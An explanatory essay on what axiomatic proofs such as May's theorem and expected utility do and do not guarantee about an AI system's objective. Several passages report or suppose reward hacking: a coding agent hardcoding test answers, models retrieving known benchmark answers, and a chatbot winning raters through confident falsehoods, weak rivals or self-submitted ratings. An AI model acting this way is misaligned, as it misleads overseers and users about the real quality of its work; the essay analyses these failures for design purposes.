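# What axiomatic justification can and cannot guarantee about an AI objective

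## What it means to justify an objective by axioms

An AI system's objective is the quantity that designers build or train it to increase, such as points in a game, the share of customers who click, or a human judge's rating of an answer. Designers often choose this quantity for convenience. Occasionally, they instead list conditions that any acceptable objective ought to meet and prove mathematically that only one formula meets them all. Economists have argued this way about voting rules since the middle of the twentieth century, and AI researchers have adopted the method. Such a proof's implications for a system that pursues the formula are less obvious than they look.

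### Objectives and proxies

A simple agent with an objective lists its possible actions, estimates how likely each outcome is under each action, and picks the action with the highest expected score, which is the average score weighted by those probabilities. For example, a coding agent's score might be the number of tests, out of ten, that its program passes. Patching one line is certain to pass eight tests. Rewriting the whole function has a 70% chance of passing all ten and a 30% chance of passing only four, so its expected score is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2. The agent rewrites the function because 8.2 is higher than 8.

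The number of passed tests is a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for what the designers want, which is a program that works. The proxy is tolerably good for choosing between patching and rewriting. But if the agent searches for longer, it may find a third action, which is to write a program that recognises the ten test inputs and prints the ten expected answers. That program is certain to score 10, but it is useless on any other input. The score function is the same as before, but the agent has considered more options, and a wider search is more likely to reach unusual ones that score well without achieving the proxy's purpose. Adversarial optimization is a search, by an AI system or a person, for options that score well on an objective while defeating its purpose.

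Trained language models show a version of this. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how it usually happens. Early in training, a high proxy score goes with real quality, but strong optimization then pushes the model towards kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case, in which models kept putting goblins and gremlins into their metaphors. According to Rogero's retelling in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), OpenAI had made a reward model (a learned function that scores an AI system's answers, usually fitted to human comparisons) to encourage a "Nerdy" persona. Answers that mentioned mischievous creatures happened to score higher than similar answers that didn't. The models learned to mention creatures,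 and OpenAI then trained new models on those outputs.

A more important case, also reported by Rogero, is an audit by Cursor, which had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a software benchmark. According to the audit, 63% of the successful solutions came from retrieving a known answer rather than working one out. It is unclear whether more capable models do this more often. Rogero calls the results mixed, and *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. There are also formal results on when a proxy can be gamed, but the informal idea is enough for now.

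### From wishes to axioms

Suppose designers want a voting rule to be "fair". Fairness is a desideratum, a property they want the rule to have, but as stated it is too vague to prove anything from. An axiom is a condition, set in advance, that any acceptable rule must satisfy and that is precise enough to reason from, such as "If two voters swap ballots, the result stays the same". Turning a desideratum into an axiom takes considerable judgement. *On the axiomatic method and its recent applications to game theory* (Thomson, 2001) contains a user's guide to the method that covers common mistakes in formulating axioms.

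An axiom also needs a domain, the set of situations over which it is supposed to hold. *The probability of satisfying axioms* (Bardier, 2025) defines a class of problems as a set of possible inputs together with a set of possible outcomes, and a rule as something that assigns an outcome to every input. On the standard reading, a rule satisfies an axiom only if it does so across the entire domain, so it fails if it violates the axiom on even one input. Bardier proposes instead to measure how often a rule satisfies an axiom, so that a rule that fails only in rare cases still scores well. Some axioms constrain each outcome separately. Others, like the one about swapped ballots, compare the outcomes of two related inputs, so they can't be checked by looking at a single election.

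After choosing axioms and a domain, one hopes to find a characterization theorem, a proof that exactly one rule, or one family of rules, satisfies all the axioms. The best-known small example is about majority voting.

### May's theorem with three voters

The theorem comes from May's *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision* (1952). Suppose three voters choose between two options, X and Y, with no abstentions. A profile lists how each voter voted, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible profiles. A rule assigns X, Y or a tie to each profile, so there are 3⁸ = 6,561 possible rules, nearly all of them unreasonable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* states May's four axioms roughly as follows.

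- Universal domain: the rule returns a result for every possible profile.
- Anonymity: rearranging the same votes among the voters does not change the result.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too, and a tie stays a tie.
- Positive responsiveness: if X is winning or tied and some voters move from Y to X, then X wins outright. The same goes for Y.

The count of 6,561 already assumes universal domain. Anonymity means that the result can depend only on the number of votes for X. That number is 0, 1, 2 or 3, so a rule now consists of four results, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 rules. Neutrality requires the result for three votes to be the reverse of the result for none, and the result for two votes to be the reverse of the result for one. Only two of the four results can then be chosen freely, which leaves 3² = 9 rules.

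Positive responsiveness removes eight of the nine rules, leaving only majority rule. Suppose that two votes out of three were not enough for X to win, so that the result was Y or a tie. By neutrality, the result with one vote for X would then be X or a tie. But if X wins or ties with one vote, positive responsiveness makes X the outright winner with two, which contradicts the supposition. So X wins with two votes and, by responsiveness again, with three. By neutrality, Y wins when X has one vote or none.

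The argument for any number of voters, with abstentions allowed, is hardly longer. Hansen (2009), in *A set of independent necessary and sufficient conditions for simple majority decision*, gives it in three steps. If X and Y have equal votes, reversing every vote leaves the totals unchanged, so the result must stay the same when reversed, which is true only of a tie. One extra vote for X breaks the tie in favour of X, and each further vote keeps X ahead. By neutrality, the same holds for Y when Y leads.

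None of the four axioms is redundant. Drop any one and a different rule gets in:

| Axiom dropped | A rule that satisfies the other three | Result with two votes for X and one for Y |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | A unanimous choice wins; otherwise the rule returns nothing at all | None, not even a tie |
| Anonymity | The first voter decides alone | Whichever option the first voter chose |
| Neutrality | X wins only with all three votes; otherwise Y wins | Y |
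| Positive responsiveness | A unanimous choice wins; every split vote is a tie | Tie |

Some of these rules violate neutrality for a good reason. For example, a jury that must be unanimous to convict favors acquittal on purpose, because of the presumption of innocence. Without neutrality, though, the remaining axioms no longer determine a single rule. With a hundred voters, X might need 51 votes, 67, or all hundred, and each of these thresholds satisfies anonymity and positive responsiveness. The threshold is a free parameter, which is a number or functional form that the axioms leave open and the designer chooses.

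The exact wording of an axiom matters as much as its presence. Manning (2025), in *A tour of social choice theory*, uses a weaker form of positive responsiveness, in which extra support for X must never hurt X but need not break a tie. Three of the nine rules above satisfy this version: majority rule, the unanimity-or-tie rule in the table, and the rule that always declares a tie. Manning recovers majority rule by also requiring as few ties as possible. The two versions could both be described as "the result should respond to the voters", but the weaker one needs this extra condition to single out majority rule.

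If a set of axioms is even slightly too demanding, no rule satisfies all of them, and a proof of this is called an impossibility theorem. For example, when two voters disagree and ties are forbidden, no rule can satisfy both anonymity and neutrality. If the voters swap ballots, anonymity requires the same result as before, but the swap also reverses every vote, so neutrality requires the opposite result. Manning states this theorem for every even number of voters. Arrow's famous theorem concerns rules that turn individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. If such a rule respects unanimous rankings, and ranks any two options without regard to where voters place the others, it must copy one voter's ranking every time.

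### What the four axioms leave open

May's axioms concern only how votes determine the result, so majority rule satisfies all four whether or not the voters are likely to be right. Suppose either X or Y is the right answer and each of three voters independently picks it with probability 0.6. The majority is then right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648, slightly more often than any one voter. If each voter's probability is 0.4 instead, the majority is right only 35% of the time, less often than any one voter. The encyclopedia gives the general result, Condorcet's jury theorem: as the number of independent voters grows, the chance of a correct majority approaches 1 if each is better than a coin toss, and approaches 0 if each is worse.

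The axioms also don't cover who chose X and Y as the options. Suppose there is a third option, Z, and three voters rank the options X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. By two votes to one, X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X. Whoever picks the pair therefore decides the winner. Someone who wants Z, for example, need only hold a vote between Z and X, and that vote would satisfy May's conditions. May thought that choosing among many options reduces to choosing between pairs. Arrow replied, in a passage that Hansen quotes, that this would be true only if the group's choices never formed such a cycle. Arrow added that with more than two options, many methods satisfy May's conditions, including plurality voting and adding up ranks. May's conditions therefore single out majority rule only when there are two options.

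A voter may also submit more than one ballot. Suppose two people want X and one wants Y, and the one who wants Y submits three ballots. Y now wins 3 to 2. If anything, anonymity makes this worse, because it forbids the rule from considering whose ballots they are. *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* (Wagman and Conitzer, 2008) examines which rule for two options does best if nobody may ever gain from extra ballots. When extra ballots are free, the best neutral rule picks an option that has every vote and otherwise flips a coin, even at 100 votes to 1. This is the last rule in the table above, with a coin toss for the tie. A designer who wants to prevent anyone from gaining by duplicate voting therefore has to give up positive responsiveness, which seemed the most harmless of the four axioms.

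Another repair gives up neutrality. *Safe Voting* (2020) starts from May's theorem and calls majority rule "the *only* natural voting rule to consider". To protect against fake voters, it then adds votes for the status quo, in proportion to the size of the electorate, before counting. That may well be sensible, but May's theorem no longer supports the result, because the rule now favours one of the options.

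### Three claims that are easy to run together

When someone says that axioms justify an objective, they could be making any of three claims:

1. The axioms are acceptable.
2. The formula follows from the axioms.
3. A system that maximizes the formula behaves well.

A theorem establishes only the second claim, that certain conditions are equivalent to a rule. For May's theorem, that claim is about as secure as a claim can be, because Gammie, in *May's Theorem*, has written out a general version of the proof for a computer to check line by line. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *What Are Axiomatizations Good For?*, similarly describe the representation theorems of economics as "no more than equivalence results", then discuss how economists can still use them.

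The first claim needs an argument about values and about the case at hand. Anonymity, for example, is open to dispute when one voter stands to lose a house and the other two barely care. The encyclopedia cites a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that when stakes differ, a majority rule that weights each person's vote by their stake maximizes total utility. Someone who finds this persuasive can agree that May's proof is valid but reject anonymity as a premise, so the proof gives them no reason to accept its conclusion.

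The third claim is mostly empirical, and it gets harder to establish once a system is maximizing the objective. May's theorem takes the ballots as given. A chatbot whose objective is to win a majority of three raters against a rival answer could do so by writing the better answer. But if the raters cannot check the facts, a confident falsehood may work as well. If the chatbot can influence which rival answer they see, a weak rival will help it win. If it can submit ratings itself, it can win with few or none of the raters' votes. In each case majority rule counts the ballots correctly and the score goes up. Finding out which of these the chatbot would do requires examining what it can affect and how it behaves under training, neither of which the proof addresses.

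## What economists say axiomatizations are for

If a characterization theorem only shows that a formula is equivalent to a list of axioms, it is unclear what the axioms add. Gilboa and colleagues ask this about their own field, decision theory, where economists have been proving such theorems for most of a century. They answer that axioms persuade people, and that persuading people can be useful scientific work. Applying this answer to AI requires care, because they mostly discuss theories that describe how people behave, whereas designers choose an AI's objective.

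### Equivalence and fit

In decision theory, the axioms are usually conditions on choices that someone could in principle observe. The formula contains things that nobody can observe directly, such as a person's utility (how much they value an outcome). Suppose a person chooses between each pair of tea, coffee and water. The three pairs allow 2³ = 8 possible patterns of choice. Six fit a ranking of the drinks, and the other two go round in a circle, for example tea over coffee, coffee over water, and water over tea. The axiom of transitivity rules out exactly those two circles. The formula "give each drink a different number and choose the higher one" can produce exactly the other six patterns. Observing a circle would therefore refute both the axiom and the formula, and observing any other pattern would refute neither.

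Proving the theorem therefore can't make a theory fit the data any better. In Gilboa and colleagues' example, if 78% of the people in a data set choose as if they were maximizing utility, then the same 78% satisfy the equivalent axioms.

The theorem shows that only the order of the numbers matters. Giving tea, coffee and water the values 3, 2 and 1 leads to the same choices as giving them 100, 2 and 1, so the 100 is not evidence that the person loves tea.

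### Three reasons to prove the theorem anyway

Gilboa and colleagues sort the usual justifications for axiomatization into three kinds. The meta-scientific kind concerns how scientists ought to work. In the first half of the twentieth century, many economists accepted that theoretical terms should connect to observations and that theories should be refutable. Axioms about choices gave "utility" a definite meaning and gave economists a way to measure it.

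Normative axiomatizations are used to give advice. Someone may resist being told to put a number on everything they care about and maximize it, especially where emotions are involved. The same person will probably agree that they should be able to compare any two options and that their preferences shouldn't be circular. The theorem then shows that, by accepting these axioms, they have agreed to choose as a utility maximizer would. The paper calls this role of axioms "obvious and compelling", but adds that a set of axioms may be convincing in one context and not in another.

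Most of their paper is about the descriptive kind, the one they find puzzling. They ask why an economist who wants to predict behaviour would care about a theorem that leaves every prediction unchanged.

The paper says little about axioms like May's. It sets social choice aside early as outside its topic, and later mentions briefly that axioms in that field try to capture fairness or optimality rather than represent data. It describes their rhetorical value as similar to that of axioms in normative decision theory. Axioms for an AI objective are also normative, since designers need reasons to want the objective and don't need it to match anyone's past choices. The paper's support for axiomatizing AI objectives therefore comes from a few paragraphs that it presents as uncontroversial, and its detailed argument is about something else.

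They use "rhetoric" to mean reasoning that would truly convince a person, and that the person might use in the next debate. They also compare axiomatizations to framing effects, since a rule that looks unreasonable in one form may look compelling in another. This ought to work in both directions. If a formula has a consequence that seems plainly wrong, at least one of the equivalent axioms must be less reasonable than it looked. Economists have reasoned this way. Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2022), in *Economic Theory*, report that after Arrow's impossibility theorem, many economists decided that his independence condition was less compelling than it had first seemed.

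For descriptive work, the 2019 version of the argument names three situations in which axioms can help:

- Undeveloped theories: economists are choosing a framework and it is too early to see how well its theories will fit.
- Failed theories: every available theory has known counterexamples, and someone still has to choose the least bad one. The authors quote the psychologist Amos Tversky: "show me the axiom and I'll design the experiment that refutes it".
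- Untestable theories: the relevant experiment is impractical or unethical. Laboratory stakes, for example, are far too low to show how traders behave when a fortune is at risk.

Objectives for highly capable AI systems often fall under the first or third description, because nobody has yet built the systems that would pursue them. Axioms may then be the best guidance available, but they are a substitute for evidence, and evidence should replace them when it becomes available.

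### How expected utility won over its critics

Expected utility theory holds that people facing risk choose, or should choose, the option with the highest probability-weighted utility. Von Neumann and Morgenstern gave axioms for it in the 1940s, but leading economists were still arguing between 1948 and 1951 about whether it deserved special status. According to Gilboa and colleagues, Paul Samuelson, Jacob Marschak and Harry Markowitz tended to see it as one member of a broad family of preferences that economists already used.

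Samuelson was the most striking convert to expected utility theory. According to Moscati (2016), *How economists came to accept expected utility theory*, he wrote three papers attacking the axioms between mid-April and early May 1950, but was a resolute supporter by 1952. Moscati reconstructs the change from letters that Samuelson exchanged with Leonard Savage, Milton Friedman and Marschak between May and September 1950. The correspondence also led Savage to revise his reasons for supporting the theory.

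Much of the persuasion came from Savage's letters. In one argument, Savage derived independence, the most disputed axiom, from what he called the sure-thing principle. This says that if two options give the same result whenever some event happens, the choice between them shouldn't depend on what that result is. Nobody could yet appeal to the theory's record, because its usefulness and its failures in experiments only became known later.

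The episode is good evidence that axioms can change expert opinion, but weaker evidence that the experts ended up with the right theory. In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg described situations in which people prefer bets with known odds to bets with unknown odds, in a way that no single set of probabilities can explain. Dekel and Lipman (2009), in *How (Not) to Do Decision Theory*, note that Ellsberg was "considerably surprised" to find that the example conflicted with the sure-thing principle. So the principle that had helped win economists over also turned out to be where the theory was vulnerable. Dekel and Lipman count this in favour of axioms, because without them it would have been much less clear which general property the example called into question.

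### How a dominance axiom changed prospect theory

Prospect theory, which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, describes how people actually choose between gambles. It measures outcomes as gains and losses from a reference point and replaces each probability with a decision weight. The 1979 paper axiomatized the theory only partially, but the theory still succeeded because it fitted people's choices well in the simple gambles it covered, those with at most two outcomes apart from the reference point.

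Economists needed a version for gambles with many outcomes. The obvious extension followed a formula that Ward Edwards had suggested in 1954. If the outcomes are x₁, …, xₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the value of the gamble is

f(p₁)v(x₁) + f(p₂)v(x₂) + … + f(pₙ)v(xₙ),

where v is the value of an outcome and f turns probabilities into weights.

Suppose v is just the amount in dollars, f(1) = 1, and f(0.1) = 0.15, so that a small probability gets extra weight. The formula values a certain $100 at 100. It values a lottery with ten equally likely prizes of $91, $92 and so on up to $100 at 0.15 × 955 = 143.25, although the lottery never pays more than $100 and usually pays less. The formula therefore violates first-order stochastic dominance, the axiom that if one gamble is at least as likely as another to pay more than any given amount, it should not score lower.

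The only increasing f that avoids this problem brings back expected utility. If a gamble pays $100 with probability p + q, changing it to pay $100 with probability p and $99.99 with probability q should barely affect its value, so f(p) + f(q) has to equal f(p + q). An increasing f with this property is proportional to probability. Peter Fishburn pointed out the problem in 1978, in a comment on a model that Jagdish Handa had published the year before.

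In 1982 John Quiggin proposed fixing this by applying f to running totals of probability, counted from the best prize to the worst. The best prize in the example gets weight f(0.1), the next gets f(0.2) − f(0.1), and the last gets f(1) − f(0.9). These weights add up to f(1) − f(0) = 1, so the lottery's value is a weighted average of amounts between $91 and $100 and can't exceed $100. Tversky and Kahneman adopted this approach in their 1992 version, cumulative prospect theory, and gave axioms for it.

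Gilboa and colleagues treat this as a case that testing alone would not have settled. They argue that participants get confused when there are many prizes and that any specific formula would probably fail, so it was safer to extend the well-tested simple theory by a theoretical argument. They admit that their account rests on personal impressions and that no professional historian has analysed the episode. They also note that the 1979 paper had already used the ranked form when both outcomes were gains or both were losses. Still, the mathematics leaves little doubt that dominance ruled out a formula people were seriously considering, though it left the curve f as a free parameter.

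### When the axioms hold but the name is wrong

The paper's most useful warning is that an economist may be wrong to call the derived numbers "utility" or "belief" even if a person's choices satisfy the axioms. Choices that violate the axioms do show that something is wrong with the model.

Amartya Sen gives an example of choices that no fixed set of values for the options can explain. A guest likes large apples but always takes the second largest to avoid looking greedy. When offered a large, a medium and a small apple, the guest takes the medium one. When offered only the medium and the small, the guest takes the small one. The first choice would make the medium apple better than the small one, while the second would make it worse.

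One can restore the axioms by redefining the options. "The medium apple when a larger one is available" and "the medium apple when it is the largest" are then different outcomes, with different effects on the guest's reputation. This is sensible in theory, but a data set of apples taken won't include reputation. Dekel and Lipman also make the more general point that one can explain any behaviour if there are no limits on how one defines the outcomes. A designer who keeps redefining outcomes until the axioms hold can therefore no longer use violations of the axioms to detect problems.

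Robert Aumann's example is more worrying because checking the axioms would not reveal the error. Suppose a man's wife is about to have a dangerous operation, and he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. Money would be worth three times as much to him if she lived. A bet that pays $1 if she survives is therefore worth ½ × 3 = 1.5 to him, and one that pays $1 if she dies is worth ½ × 1 = 0.5. Savage's method infers probabilities from bets by assuming that a dollar is worth the same in either case. Since the man values the first bet three times as highly, the method concludes that he gives her a ¾ chance of surviving, when he actually gives her ½. Yet he prefers more money to less whatever happens, and his choices satisfy all of Savage's axioms.

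Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, traces the problem to a tacit convention that the value of an outcome doesn't depend on which event occurs. The axioms are consistent with this convention but don't imply it, so the inferred probabilities need not be beliefs.

Economists disagree about how much this matters. Gilboa and colleagues would ask the man what he thinks, since self-reports could reveal that the inferred probability is wrong. Dekel and Lipman, discussing an example with the same arithmetic, say they would ignore a psychologist's measurement of the "true" beliefs. Both descriptions predict the same choices, and the conventional one is easier to use. For example, a standard result is that a person who doesn't seek risk never prefers the riskier of two bets with the same average payment. At the man's real odds, a certain $1 and a bet paying $2 if his wife survives both average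 $1, yet he prefers the bet, so the result holds for the inferred beliefs but not for his real ones.

Dekel and Lipman are right if the aim is to predict the man's next bet. But the ¼ would badly mislead a doctor who wants to know what he thinks his wife's chances are. AI designers' aims are usually closer to the doctor's. They want an objective called "freedom" or "welfare" because of what the word means, and they intend a system to increase what it names, so they shouldn't be reassured that some other description would lead to the same choices.

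A precise definition that doesn't rest on axioms about choice can also miss the concept it was meant to capture. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if, for instance, it rains on about 70% of the days for which the forecast was 70%. Gilboa and colleagues cite a 1998 result by Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra that a forecaster can pass this plausible test of knowledge without any substantial knowledge of what is being predicted.

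### What a good set of axioms contributes

Dekel and Lipman are more willing than Gilboa and colleagues to say that axioms improve descriptive theory itself. Gilboa and colleagues say that benefits such as marking out a theory's scope or guiding experiments help the scientist rather than the theory, because they don't change the theory's content. Dekel and Lipman reply, in effect, that a formula's predictions are often hard to see just by looking at it, and that stating them clearly is part of what a positive theory is for. The dispute is partly about labels, since both sides agree that the theorem adds no new predictions.

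One half of a characterization theorem shows that the formula satisfies the axioms. This half is usually easy to prove, and it is enough to establish that an observation which breaks an axiom refutes the formula. The other half shows that anything satisfying the axioms must follow the formula. It is usually much harder to prove, but Dekel and Lipman consider it worth proving because, without it, the formula might have a further, perhaps very undesirable, implication that nobody has noticed.

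They give the example of a model in which a person holds several possible sets of probabilities and judges each option by the set that is worst for that option. The full theorem shows that, beyond standard conditions, the model requires only a weakened independence axiom and a mild preference for hedging. The person therefore doesn't have to be extremely pessimistic, even though the rule sounds that way.

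Even a complete list of axioms can be hard to interpret, because axioms may together have consequences that none has alone. Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer's model of temptation has one axiom that is plainly about temptation and another, a version of independence, that looks like a mathematical convenience. Dekel, Lipman and Aldo Rustichini later described intuitive kinds of temptation that the two axioms together rule out. This suggests checking an AI objective's technical axioms at least as carefully as the ones with attractive names.

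Dekel and Lipman also warn against axioms that merely repeat the formula. In one of their own models, a person facing a menu isn't sure which dish they will give in to, and values the menu as if it were a lottery over its dishes. Dekel and Lipman could have assumed as an axiom that every menu is as good as some lottery over its dishes, which would have been true of the model but taught readers nothing. They are also suspicious of strong conclusions from weak assumptions, because they think the conclusion must be weaker or the assumptions stronger than they appear. A complicated model that predicts badly may still have an axiomatization.

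Thomson, whose 2001 guide is about designing rules for sharing resources and settling conflicts, asks whether the axioms in a characterization are logically and conceptually independent. Logical independence means that no axiom follows from the rest, as the four rules in the table for May's theorem show. Conceptual independence means putting different ideas in different axioms. If May had combined anonymity and neutrality into a single "symmetry" axiom, a reader who wanted juries to favour acquittal would have had to reject equal treatment of jurors too.

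Thomson considers it a mistake to start a study from the hope of neatly characterizing a particular rule. Endriss and Schmidtlein (2025), in *What's in an axiom?*, summarize his advice as starting from properties that matter instead. Thomson (2023) goes further in *Characterizations and Impossibilities*, arguing that the main aim of axiomatic work is to find out what axioms imply in various combinations and what one must give up to get each of them, rather than to characterize particular rules.

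Decision theorists are less strict about whether the axioms come before the formula. Dekel and Lipman think a formula can be worth exploring before anyone has found its axioms, and their advice on good axiomatizations takes the formula as given. That is reasonable when the formula can be judged by how well it predicts behaviour. An AI objective must be justified in some other way, and if its designers defend it by its axioms, Thomson's stricter standard seems right. Even in design, though, a characterization may not be the right main goal. Schummer and Serizawa (2019) raise this question for markets in *The Role of Characterizations in Market Design*, since each industry has its own constraints.

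In the interview *William Thomson* (Chun and Chambers, 2021), Thomson proposes informally checking whether the man on the street would understand the idea behind each axiom and endorse it in at least some circumstances. He accepts less compelling technical axioms as "crutches" when a problem is otherwise intractable, hoping that later work can do without them.

In the interview, Thomson also answers two common criticisms. One is that work on fairness is unscientific because it involves value judgements. Thomson replies that working out what a value judgement implies is value-free, and that judges, administrators and citizens can make the judgement itself. The other is that social choice theory mostly produces impossibility theorems. Thomson responds that researchers aren't to blame for the answers to legitimate questions, and that more structured problems often have better answers.

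Thomson concedes that a problem studied axiomatically shouldn't be too complex or involve too many parameters. Dividing a bankrupt firm's assets among n creditors suits the method well because n + 1 numbers describe the whole problem: the n claims and the amount available. This limit matters for AI because no comparably short list describes the situations that a general-purpose agent may face. Thomson also wants designers to test their rules in practice, where people may care about problems that theorists had dismissed.

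### Constrained, misled or rationalized

This literature suggests three verdicts on the axioms behind an objective, each with a test that someone other than the designer can carry out.

| Verdict | What it means | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | The axioms ruled out designs that were live options | Find a design that people had proposed or used, show which axiom it breaks, and show that designers dropped or changed it for that reason |
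| Misled | The axioms gave false confidence | Find a case where every axiom holds and the objective scores well but the thing it is named after is missing, and show that people relied on the name |
| Rationalized | Designers fitted the axioms to a choice already made | Show that the formula came first and that the axioms exclude no serious rival, except through conditions with no independent reason behind them |

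Prospect theory passes the test for "constrained". Handa had published a version of the simple weighted sum, it violated dominance, and the 1992 theory used a different formula. Impossibility theorems can constrain in the same sense. Gilboa and colleagues say Arrow first searched for a better voting method and turned to proving impossibility only after repeated failures. Because of his theorem, other researchers did not have to repeat the search. An axiom does not constrain in this sense if it excludes only rules that nobody would have used, even if there are thousands of them, and most of the 6,561 voting rules for three voters were never serious candidates.

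Aumann's husband meets the first half of the test for "misled". The second half depends on what someone does with the inferred probability. A doctor who takes it for the husband's opinion makes a mistake, but a bookmaker who uses it to predict the husband's bets does not. To tell whether a theorem has misled designers, one would therefore need to look at how they describe their objective and what they don't test because of the theorem. For example, if an objective called "freedom" counts the options a person has, one could look for a case in which the count rises while the person becomes less free, then check whether the designers had treated the count as a safeguard.

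"Rationalized" is the hardest verdict to establish because it concerns motives. One sign is an odd exception in an axiom. Gilboa and colleagues imagine restricting the independence axiom to lotteries whose prizes are prime numbers of dollars. The restricted axiom assumes less than the original, so it should be easier to believe, but readers would suspect that the author knew it failed for other prizes. Excluding lotteries with probabilities below 0.1 would be less suspicious, because experiments have shown that people misunderstand small probabilities, which is a reason for the exclusion whether or not anyone wants to justify the formula.

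Publication dates help show whether axioms influenced the choice of a formula, but they are not conclusive. Quiggin's formula appeared ten years before Tversky and Kahneman's axioms for cumulative prospect theory, yet dominance was one of the original reasons for using that formula and had already counted against a published competitor.

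## Expected utility as the objective of a rational agent

Expected utility is the most influential objective defended with axioms. Economists came to accept it as a theory of choice under risk. Some AI researchers go further and predict that any sufficiently capable AI system will maximize expected utility, whatever its designers intended. Both uses rely on the same theorem, but the prediction needs additional premises.

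### The four axioms

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. Mixing two lotteries, p and r, means playing p with probability α and r otherwise. An agent weakly prefers p to q if it considers p at least as good as q. It strictly prefers p to q if it weakly prefers p to q but not q to p, and it is indifferent if it weakly prefers each to the other. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms are usually stated as follows.

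- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers at least one of them to the other.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers p to q and q to r, it weakly prefers p to r.
- Continuity: if the agent strictly prefers p to q and q to r, then some mixture of p and r is strictly better than q, and some other mixture of them is strictly worse.
- Independence: the agent weakly prefers p to q exactly when it weakly prefers a mixture of p and r to the same mixture of q and r, for any r and any α greater than 0.

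Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes, such as a death so bad that no amount of money could compensate for even a tiny chance of it. Independence is the axiom people are best known for breaking. In the first of two choices devised by Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second, many of them also prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Both choices are about whether to give up an 11% chance of $1 million for a 10% chance of $5 million. They differ only in what happens the other 89% of the time. Under independence, that shouldn't matter, because it is the same for both options within each choice.

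With finitely many outcomes, an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some function u gives each outcome x a number such that the agent weakly prefers p to q if and only if

Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x).

If another function v also represents the agent's preferences, then v(x) = a·u(x) + b for some constants a > 0 and b.

*From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) uses the example of holidays in Paris, Rome and a remote village. Suppose Paris is the best and the village the worst, and set u(Paris) = 1 and u(village) = 0. Then u(Rome) is the chance of Paris, with the village otherwise, that would be exactly as good as a guaranteed trip to Rome. If that chance is 70%, then u(Rome) = 0.7.

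Now suppose lottery A gives a 50% chance of Paris, lottery B gives a 60% chance of Rome, and both otherwise give the village. By independence, we can replace Rome in B with its equivalent, a 70% chance of Paris. B is then as good as a 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% chance of Paris, so the agent prefers A. These chances of Paris, 0.5 and 0.42, are the expected utilities of A and B.

Multiplying every utility by 4 and adding 1 gives 5, 3.8 and 1. A still scores higher than B, by 3 to 2.68. Squaring the original utilities gives 1, 0.49 and 0, which keeps the holidays in the same order but changes some choices. The agent prefers a guaranteed trip to Rome (0.7) to a 60% chance of Paris (0.6), but with the squared utilities the chance of Paris scores higher (0.6 against 0.49). So the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order, unlike in the earlier example with tea, coffee and water.

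The axioms place no other constraints on the utility function u. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and one that wants as many healthy patients as possible can both satisfy them, so the theorem alone can't justify a particular goal.

### Why a capable agent might satisfy the axioms

Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-improving AI systems would tend to adopt utility functions, because inconsistent preferences, which violate the axioms, lead an agent to waste resources. The standard illustration is a money pump, a series of trades that each look good to the agent but together are certain to leave it worse off.

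Suppose an agent strictly prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and would pay $1 to swap whichever one it has for the one it prefers to it. It starts with C.

1. A trader offers B in return for C and $1. The agent accepts.
2. The trader offers A in return for B and $1. The agent accepts.
3. The trader offers C in return for A and $1. The agent accepts.

The agent has C again and is $3 poorer, and the trader can start over. An agent with transitive preferences can't be exploited this way. More elaborate money pumps work against agents that look ahead, and others work against agents that violate independence. The argument is that if competitors, designers or the agent itself keep removing such weaknesses, the result will be an expected utility maximizer.

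In 2018 the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that an agent's utility function can cover whole histories of the world, and that almost any behaviour then maximizes some utility function. For example, the agent that has just lost $3 maximizes a utility function that assigns 1 to every history in which it accepts those three trades and 0 to every other history. Saying that the trader exploited the agent assumes that the agent cares about the goods and money it ends up with, and not about the trades themselves. The same problem with redefining outcomes came up with Sen's apples, but it is more serious here because the prediction is supposed to tell people what AI systems will do.

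One reply is that some utility functions are much simpler than others. "Earn as much money as possible" is short and predicts a great deal, while the function in the last paragraph only assigns a 1 to the agent's recorded behaviour and so predicts nothing new. Companies also train AI agents to achieve results, such as a working program or a completed sale, so we can reasonably expect those agents to care about results. This reply may well be right, but its conclusion depends on how companies train agents, and the axioms contribute much less to it than they first seemed to.

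### Whether money pumps require completeness

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher who works on AI safety, raised a different objection in 2023. He argued that no theorem proves that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be exploitable. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is among those often cited as proof, but completeness is one of its premises, and it isn't about exploitation.

An agent violates completeness if it has a preferential gap between two options p and q, meaning it neither weakly prefers p to q nor weakly prefers q to p. Unlike indifference, a gap can persist when one option is slightly improved. Suppose an agent has no strict preference between Paris and Rome, but strictly prefers Rome with $100 to Rome alone. If it is indifferent between Paris and Rome, transitivity requires it to prefer Rome with $100 to Paris. If it has a gap, it may still have no preference between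 Rome with $100 and Paris. People often have gaps like this between very different careers.

An agent with gaps in its preferences can also be money-pumped. The agent starts with Rome and $100. It swaps this for Paris, since it has no preference against doing so, and then swaps Paris for Rome alone for the same reason, losing $100. It can avoid the loss by never accepting an option that is worse than one it has already given up. After giving up Rome and $100, it would refuse Rome alone and keep Paris.

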